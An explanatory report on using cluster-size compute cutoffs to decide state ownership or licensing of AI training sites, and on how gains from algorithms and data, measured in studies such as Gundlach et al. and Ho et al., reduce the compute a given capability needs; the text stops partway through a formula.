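# Algorithmic efficiency and cluster-size cutoffs for state ownership or licensing of AI training sites

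## What a cluster-size cutoff is and why state-ownership proposals use one

Developers train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model by running a program that processes vast quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Training the most capable models takes months and requires many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Chips networked closely enough to train one model together form a cluster. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest clusters, and since 2023 governments have been working out how closely to monitor them. Some writers and politicians go further and want the state to control the most advanced training.

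A cluster-size cutoff is one way to set where that control would begin. The law specifies a computing capacity, and any facility above it must belong to the state or hold a state licence. A facility below it, called a sub-threshold cluster, can stay in private hands without a licence. Inspectors can check whether a facility exceeds the cutoff by counting its chips. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a cutoff that covers every worrying site this year may miss some a few years later.

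### From capacity to training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer spends on training one model. A cluster's capacity is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. The two are linked by a simple product:

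training compute = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the rate the chips could reach in theory. Utilisation is the share of that rate a real training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s that runs at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) delivers roughly 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 as 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of its much stronger successor GPT-4 as 2 × 10^25, so the example run uses about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

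A cutoff on capacity limits only the first of the three terms. A cluster half as large reaches the same total in 180 days, and a cluster a tenth as large reaches it in 900, which is longer than most developers would wait. The cutoff therefore limits how fast a private operator can accumulate training compute.

Measuring a cluster's capacity avoids the dispute over what to count as training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on broad data, and leave out trial runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A cluster's chip count is the same under either method, but it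 depends on where one cluster ends and the next begins.

### The cutoff in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set one cutoff for models and another for clusters. The model cutoff was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The cluster cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. It applied only to machines in a single data centre that were "transitively" connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, meaning that every machine could reach every other through a chain of such links. Because the order used the theoretical maximum, how heavily a cluster was used did not matter. Two sites in different cities, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, were not covered, however well their owner could make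 them work together.

Crossing either threshold triggered only reporting requirements. Companies did not need permission to build a cluster or train a model, and the state took no ownership. A company that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the threshold had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A company developing a model above the other threshold had to report its training plans, its security measures, who held the weights, and the results of its safety tests. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the Secretary was then to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

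A developer could have stayed well under the cluster line and still crossed the model line in an ordinary training period. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the cutoff passes 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster with a peak of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the cutoff, passes it in 90 days. This hardly mattered for a reporting rule, because the model line would have covered the run anyway. A rule that decided ownership by capacity alone would not cover the smaller cluster.

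Bills in Congress have since used size thresholds again, still without proposing state ownership. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary, describes two bills. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would bar the construction or upgrading of AI data centres. One of its tests is whether a site built for dense server racks or liquid cooling has more than 20 megawatts of electrical capacity. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause all work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 order, until a new federal department had issued safety rules.

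### The argument over state control

Calls for state control of AI grew in 2026, including from people who agree on little else. In May the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry, as states have done with nuclear weapons and central banks. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* summarises their reasons before responding to them: the technology could do great harm in the wrong hands, a few firms are gaining political as well as economic power from it, and the public paid for much of the underlying research. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes that the state use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensating their owners. The Act was also the legal basis for the Biden order's reporting duties. Schneier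 on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* adds that a public owner could ration training resources according to their costs and benefits to the public, whereas rival companies now duplicate each other's training runs.

Industry figures have raised the prospect too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, were a government project, though according to Futurism he also thought this unlikely on the current path. His remark came amid a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that such a dispute makes nationalisation plausible, because the developer insists on limits to the use of its model, the military customer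 refuses to accept a supplier's veto, and the state is likely to harden its position once it cannot do without the model.

Adam Thierer rejects these proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that firms find out which ideas work by trying them in the market, and that government ownership would put officials in charge of choosing the firms and the technical approaches. He would address the risks with broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts only passive public stakes in AI companies, because a government cannot credibly act as shareholder, customer and regulator of the same firm at once. His worry also applies to computing sites, because a department that ran the largest clusters and also set the cutoff would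 have a motive to set it where it hurt private competitors most.

Most of these proposals name companies rather than sites, which leaves them open to the question The Business Times puts to Baig and Annett: "nationalise what, exactly, and how much?" With a cluster-size cutoff, the state would take over or license only the sites where the largest training runs happen. Software firms, universities and small laboratories would carry on as before.

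Belfield makes the best case for concentrating on those places. Frontier training, the training of the largest and most capable models of the day, relies on what he calls "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", and only five to ten companies can pay for it. He estimates that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of current high-end chips, five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or start-up could afford such a run or hide it. Many steps in the supply chain also have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers.

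A state can also apply a limit on computing earlier than a limit on what a model can do. Developers can estimate the training compute before they start, but they often learn a model's capabilities only after training or releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. A state can learn about a cluster even earlier, because the owner must order the chips and secure the electricity before any training run begins.

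A state that controlled the sites might not even need to control the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which examines a single government-run programme, points out that a state with a monopoly on the required computing power would in effect ban frontier training runs everywhere else. The firms would remain private but have nowhere to train their largest models.

The Business Times objects that AI cannot be contained like uranium because the code and know-how have already spread to millions of laptops. This is a good argument against trying to recall existing models, but a weaker one against controlling the next and largest training run, which still needs a building full of chips. The objection is stronger if the next dangerous model does not need the largest building. Belfield concedes this, writing that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms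 improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

### Owning a facility and licensing its operator

Under state ownership, the state owns the buildings and chips and decides which training runs take place. Under licensing, a private operator keeps ownership and makes those decisions, but it must first get a licence, which the state can refuse or withdraw, and then meet its conditions. Proposals often treat the two as one policy, although a government would have to do very different things under each.

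A government can own AI training sites without having civil servants train the models. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissile material, and most of the plants that made it, in government hands, but private contractors have done much of the work under federal supervision. The Department of Energy still uses this arrangement at its 17 national laboratories, according to *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024). Some advocates want the same split for AI, with the government owning the infrastructure and private firms operating it. OODA Loop describes this plan but opposes it, expecting it to repeat past mistakes that stifled innovation.

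Licensing could grow out of rules like those of 2023. In Belfield's account, companies first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval before they start. Certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already need such approval. A company that refused could lose its access to advanced chips. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, published by Common Dreams in October 2026, argues for requiring permission in advance because insurance and lawsuits depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe.

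A state that owns the largest sites must buy or confiscate them and then keep replacing the chips, at costs that reach hundreds of billions of dollars by Belfield's figures. Under licensing, the operator pays those costs and the state pays for inspectors, but the state depends more on what the operator chooses to tell it.

State ownership and licensing of training sites both differ from holding shares. The small, non-voting stakes that Kalash favours would give the public part of the profits but no say over what a cluster trains. Governments can also stop a model without owning a stake or requiring a licence. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) describes how the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Those controls were applied to a model already in use, whereas a cluster-size cutoff is meant to work before training starts.

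### An input in place of an output

Governments worry about what AI models can do. The 2023 order asked for test results on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication. A cluster-size cutoff measures only computing capacity, one of the inputs to a model, and relies on a link between that capacity and what the model can do.

Training compute is linked to a model's abilities, but only loosely. More compute, with data and model size to match, lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly, while practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The link also depends on subject matter, which is why the 2023 order set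 its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. For such reasons, the article recommends using a training-compute threshold only as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Such a filter suits licensing, where that scrutiny can follow, but is a poor basis for state ownership, because the state would take the site before the scrutiny took place.

The 1946 Act required the state to own plants that could make enough material for a bomb. Capacity was a more reliable test there, because a plutonium plant's capacity is a good guide to how much plutonium it will produce. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation will deliver 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in any 90 days, now or in five years, but how capable a model its operator can train with that compute depends on the algorithms and data available at the time.

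## How better algorithms and data reduce the computing a capability needs

An operator can get a better model out of the same cluster and the same 90 days by changing the training program or the training text. Researchers measure these improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If the old method needs 6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs 2 × 10^25, the gain is 3.

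The factor can differ between small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function of training compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain performance with C FLOP, then

training compute the new method needs = C / f(C)

A training run's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. After a threefold gain, a run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at that date.

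Performance here usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in passages it was not trained on. Some researchers use test scores instead. The two measures can give different results, because a developer can choose training text that resembles the test.

### A shift of the curve or a change of its slope

For any one method, loss falls with training compute roughly as a power law:

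loss = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α depend on the method. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the loss above E falls in a straight line as compute grows, and α is the line's steepness.

Some improvements lower A without changing α. The line then shifts sideways with the same slope, and f(C) is the same at every scale, so a student with one chip and a company with 100,000 save the same proportion of their compute.

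Other improvements raise α, which steepens the line. The old and new lines move further apart as compute increases, and f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new), so the gain is scale-dependent. Suppose a gain is 2 at 10^18 FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It is then 32 at 10^22 FLOP and 512 at 10^26. A researcher who tested the method only on small models would think the improvement was modest. Scale-dependent gains can also shrink as compute increases, when a method helps small models but does little for large ones.

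### Changes to the training program

A model's architecture is the plan of calculations that turns a text into a prediction. Before 2017, leading language models were often long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses a calculation called attention to relate each word directly to all the words before it. Nearly all large language models now use transformers.

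Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute this change and later refinements save. They began with ablations, in which they put an older component back into a modern model and recorded how much more compute it then needed. Their test model had only 3.6 million parameters, or weights. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

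| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the weights | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
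| Newer schedules for the size of weight updates | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Multiplying these factors overstates their combined effect. The team built a "retro" transformer that resembled the 2017 design in four respects. The separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. An old component may do worse in a new model than it did in the old one because it suits the other components less well. Multiplying the gains claimed in a decade of papers will therefore give too high a total.

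The team also searched the literature for improvements it had not tested and estimated that together they contribute less than 10×, which keeps the total gain for small models below 100×. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated statistically that the gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000×, so most of that gain did not appear in small models.

Better optimisers, the rules for updating a model's weights, do not fill the gap. Inventors of new optimisers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers at four model sizes, tuning each carefully, and found that the gain was small and shrank as models grew. The fastest optimiser was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

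The balance between model size and data matters more. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word, so a developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a larger model. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. This approach is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it. The earlier recommendation was wrong partly because the OpenAI team had worked with small models.

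Switching from one recipe to the other requires no new inventions or chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which reviews this research for its policy consequences, interprets Gundlach and colleagues' calculation as showing that the switch brings almost no gain near 10^20 FLOP but a gain of ten times or more in the largest runs. A university training small models would therefore hardly have noticed the error.

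Mixture-of-experts models also save compute, by sending each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models to compare this design with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The compute savings grew as the active share of the model shrank and as total compute increased. To check their formula for these savings, the researchers trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active at a time. It matched the performance of a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute.

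Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts with an efficiency gain of at most 2×, which they treat as constant. Forethought thinks this understates the role of scale, and points to another study that estimated a 20× gain at 10^20 FLOP, compared with Tian and colleagues' 7× at 10^22. These two estimates are hard to reconcile because the smaller run has the larger gain, but both teams found that the gain increases with compute within their own experiments.

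*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) found the same pattern when it sorted well-known improvements into those that depend on compute and those that do not. The most powerful ones tended to depend on compute, and each of these acted directly on the attention calculation. A laboratory with few chips may reject such an improvement because the benefit is too small to see in its own tests.

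### From small experiments to the largest runs

To see how the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted a power law to each family. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. With these exponents, the formula for f(C) shows that the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.28, or about 1.9 times for every tenfold increase in compute.

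The team extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for the compute frontier of 2023. At that scale, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the move to Chinchilla scaling together contribute about 1,270×, and all the other changes in the calculation contribute about 2.6×. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain.

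On this account, much of the progress that looked like a steady supply of new ideas came from larger training runs. Developers adopted the transformer once, and its advantage over the LSTM then grew every year because they trained larger models. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. If developers trained ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers each year and changed nothing else, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs would keep rising, but their efficiency relative to dense transformers would stay at 2×, assuming, as the team does, that the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant.

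A government setting a cutoff needs the second kind of comparison, because it wants to know how much compute someone will need in 2029 to match a 2026 model. The 2026 model is already a transformer with a sensible balance of data and parameters. Its training compute reflects the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, so that advantage does not reduce the compute needed to match it later.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from algorithmic progress than small ones, and that progress at small scale has been much slower than people assumed. If their curves held up to 10^26 FLOP, the transformer's advantage would be about 50 times larger there than at 10^20 FLOP.

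That assumption is very uncertain. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, objects that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the argument extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. The dependence on scale might change over that range. He also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than larger runs.

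The team's own checks support the first objection. Changing the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, with the losses at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, gave totals from 485× to 35,860×. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because engineers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, so a large laboratory could easily repeat them at a hundred times the scale. The exact total should carry little weight until someone does. The finding that two changes account for most of the total is more reliable, since it held in all of these checks.

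Forethought and other commentators quote figures from the paper's first version, which differ from these. That version put the gain on LSTMs in small models at 6.28×, the total for 2012 to 2023 at 6,930×, and the total for 2017 to 2025 at 21,400×. Part of the difference comes from the date, because the 21,400× refers to the compute frontier of 2025, close to 10^23 FLOP, where a scale-dependent gain is larger. The newest version also fits new curves, with LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million, and takes the small-scale gain from those curves. The extrapolation is so long that a change of 0.005 in the LSTM's exponent is enough to halve the total.

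### Better data

Developers also improve the text they train models on. They remove spam and duplicates, pay experts to write examples, and generate text with other models. In distillation, for example, they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments included none of these improvements, since they used the same collection of web pages throughout.

Some researchers think that data explains most of what others call algorithmic progress. They point out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture. The obvious difference is that Qwen3's developers used more text and chose it to fit the tasks people care about. Ho largely agrees. He notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, are too alike in design for algorithms alone to explain the improvement.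 Spending on data also supports this view. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

An experiment published in September 2026 tested this directly at small scale. The experimenters chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model, and the collections from OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had recommended, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models using old recipes on new text and new recipes on old text, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice, because loss depends on which text a model is predicting.

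At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× efficiency gain, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7×. Together they gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the period, well short of the 44× that multiplying the two gains would give. The experimenters still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding the separate effects of recipe and data accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores. That calculation covers scores at a single budget, and the figure that applies to an operator who adopts both improvements is 15×.

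The choice of tests also favoured some kinds of data. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist of questions in ordinary English. Tests of programming would have ranked the collections differently. This is a problem for regulators, because an operator who wants one dangerous skill can choose data for that skill alone and ignore the average score.

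Hans Gundlach doubts that data quality deserves so much credit. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), he looks at attempts to reproduce GPT-2. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest version's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. By Karpathy's account the original had used 100 billion, which makes this a three- to fourfold saving. But OpenAI had trained on the same limited text many times, and part of the saving came from having enough fresh text. Gundlach estimates the gain from quality alone at two- to fourfold. The distinction matters for explaining past progress, but much less for a small operator today, who can download a large, clean collection and get both benefits.

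Large models may benefit less from careful data selection. The September 2026 experimenters suggest two reasons. First, useless pages take up capacity that a small model needs for other things, whereas a large model has capacity to spare. Second, strict selection leaves so little text that a large run must repeat it dozens of times, and the model learns less from each repetition. Goyal and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had earlier reported the second effect in models that link images to captions. Keeping only the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best in short training runs, but the advantage quickly faded in longer ones.

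In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared training on all of it with training on five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, however long the training lasted. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the full sample than on any of the filtered versions. These larger models could even learn something from additional pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

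Mohri and colleagues estimate that using a full archive of 240 trillion tokens without filtering could become the best choice at about 10^30 FLOP. That is five times the compute of the run Belfield thinks possible by 2030. Filtering will therefore still help in any run that a cutoff is likely to apply to this decade, although the best filter will become less strict as runs grow.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

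Karpathy's nanochat, a small program for training a language model from scratch, illustrates how these gains add up. In three hours on eight H100 chips, it trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, for $73. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which Karpathy estimates cost about $43,000. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years.

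In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, technical optimisation 2.5× and better data 8×, which multiply to 600×. He chose the numbers to see whether his general account could fit the total, and he says that he did not check them in detail and has no experience of training language models.

Only two of his four factors reduce the number of operations a capability needs. Cheaper hardware lets more people afford a cluster of a given size but does not change what the cluster can do. Optimisation mostly raises utilisation, which a cutoff based on peak capacity does not measure. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so these gains must eventually stop. The other two factors, 5× and 8×, multiply to 40×, or about 1.7× a year.

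Gundlach gets a similar rate from the NanoGPT speedrun. Since 2024, participants have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Comparing the records with GPT-2-style training in 2019, he finds that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 1.61 a year. Almost all of the speedup during the contest came from doing fewer operations, while running them faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

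The three yearly rates, 1.57×, 1.61× and 1.7×, agree less than they seem to. The speedrun keeps the data fixed, so its 1.61× comes from algorithms alone. The September 2026 experiment found only 1.24× from algorithms. Speedrun contestants tune everything for one model size and one target, and Gundlach expects that some of their tricks won't carry over to larger models. When he adds a rough allowance for better data and better use of it, his rate rises to about 2.2×. For models of this size, a fair reading of the evidence is 1.5× to 2.2× a year, though how much of that comes from algorithms and how much from data is still disputed.

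### What a sub-threshold cluster gains

A sub-threshold cluster could train far larger models than the ones in these experiments. A cluster at a third of the 2023 cutoff can deliver 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, ten million times the largest budget in the data experiment. At that scale an operator gets nearly all of the benefit that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to large developers. If a new architecture improved on the transformer the way the transformer improved on the LSTM, an operator with a tenth of a rival's compute would get a little over half the rival's gain, while a university with a millionth of it would get about a fiftieth. Scale-dependent gains therefore put universities at a severe disadvantage and companies just below the cutoff at a slight one.

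Small operators share more equally in the gains from better data when that data is public. The collections in the September 2026 experiment are public, and the evidence on filtering indicates that they help modest training runs at least as much as the largest ones. Proprietary data favors rich companies, because only they can spend billions on expert-written examples.

Forethought concludes that capping the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress if most past gains appeared only because runs grew. That would help governments that want to limit training, and it would weaken the case for restricting algorithmic research. One proposed international agreement would restrict such research as well as cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures,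 Forethought calculates that holding compute at 10^18 FLOP would have reduced the total gain from 21,400× to 155×, roughly halving the speed of progress. Most of the remaining 155× came from the one-time switch to transformers.

A cutoff on cluster size is a weaker measure than such a cap. The state or its licensees would keep training larger and larger models above the cutoff, and their researchers would discover methods whose value can be seen only at that scale. Once those methods were public, private operators below the cutoff could use them without paying for the experiments.

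The evidence also covers mainly pre-training. Much of AI's recent improvement has come from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The first reasoning models were trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though they cost more to run because each answer takes longer. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to favour larger models, since a model that never solves a problem gives the program nothing to strengthen, but nobody has yet measured how the gain from it varies with compute.

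A new method with a steeper curve would be the hardest case for a cutoff. Its gain f(C) grows with the compute the old method needed, so it would bring the largest proportional savings for the capabilities that need the most compute. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a transformer can match an LSTM run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with a few hundred times less compute. Another invention of that kind would help the owner of the largest cluster most and extend its lead, but a much smaller cluster could then reach the level that had required the largest one the year before.

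## How fast the required computing is falling

Experiments on small models suggest that the required computing falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 a year. Researchers who study the models that companies have released mostly find higher rates, from about 3× to almost 60× a year. Some of that spread is due to thin data, and some is due to people using "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities, one of which matters more for setting a cutoff.

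### Catching up and pushing ahead

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the smallest known training compute for a fixed capability falls each year. If the smallest known amount for some level was 10^25 FLOP last year and is 10^24 FLOP this year, the catch-up rate at that level is 10. Anyone with a list of models' release dates, test scores and training compute can calculate it.

The efficiency gain at the frontier concerns the developer with the largest budget. If a company trains the best model of the year with 10^26 FLOP, the gain is the compute that last year's methods would have needed to match that model, divided by 10^26. Nobody trains the matching model with last year's methods, because it would cost more and perform no better, so researchers have to infer the gain from smaller runs, as Gundlach and colleagues did by extrapolating the curves of their small LSTMs.

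Unlike the leader, followers know that the capability is within reach, and they can often read how someone reached it. They can also train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level, but it does not give the leader a higher one. The first model at a level may also have wasted compute, which a follower can avoid. Some efficiency gains are larger at larger scales, which favours the leader, but the compute needed to catch up probably still falls faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier.

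A cutoff fails once a cluster below it can train a model with the capability that the state wanted to confine to the largest sites. If the first such model took ten times the compute that a cluster below the cutoff can deliver, the gap closes in about two years at a catch-up rate of 3× a year, in one year at 10×, and in about nine months at 20×. The efficiency gain at the frontier affects how soon somebody first trains a model with the capability.

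### Fitting a curve to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the figure that later researchers compare theirs with. They collected over 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found enough information on about 231 of them. For each model they recorded the date, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the loss on one of three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a formula of this form:

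loss = A / (N × e^(g·t))^α + B / (D × e^(h·t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years since a reference date. A, B, α and β are constants. The formula treats better methods as if they enlarged the model at a yearly rate g and the dataset at a yearly rate h. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at a yearly rate of g + h.

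On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation with more data that keeps the central figure at about 3× a year and puts the interval at 1.5× to 64×.

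The estimate covers pre-training only, and it cannot separate better algorithms from better data. It also assumes that gains are the same at every scale. Versions of the formula whose exponents changed over time predicted the results almost as well, so comparing these models could not show whether gains grow with compute. The well-known total of 22,000× comes from extending the yearly rate over 2014–2023. Ho and colleagues caution that no comparison in their dataset shows a saving of even 10,000×.

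A further assumption is that all laboratories are equally efficient in any given year, although some plainly have better methods than others. Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, part of the methods' effect is attributed to the data, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if laboratories with better methods train on less data, as they may if they already lead without a huge run. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true gain in data efficiency of 45% a year. A moderate positive correlation between the quality of methods and dataset size reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and an equally strong negative correlation raised it to 93%.

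Whitfill also found a sign that the estimate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The formula for the rate of progress divides by β, so a β nine times too small makes the exponential growth rate nine times too high. A ninefold correction to the whole estimate would cut it from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. In a summary of the note, *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, Whitfill calls this "weak evidence", and Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models they studied.

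In the experiments described in the previous section, the researchers chose the compute and methods themselves, so a laboratory's choices could not bias the result. Their range of 1.5× to 2.2× is below 2.7× but well above 1.1×. The 2024 figure may therefore be somewhat too high, at least for small models, but a ninefold correction looks far too large.

### One scale for many tests

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to what recent models can do, and most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, are useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

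score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the researchers could place old and new models on one scale even if the two had never taken the same test. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

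They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

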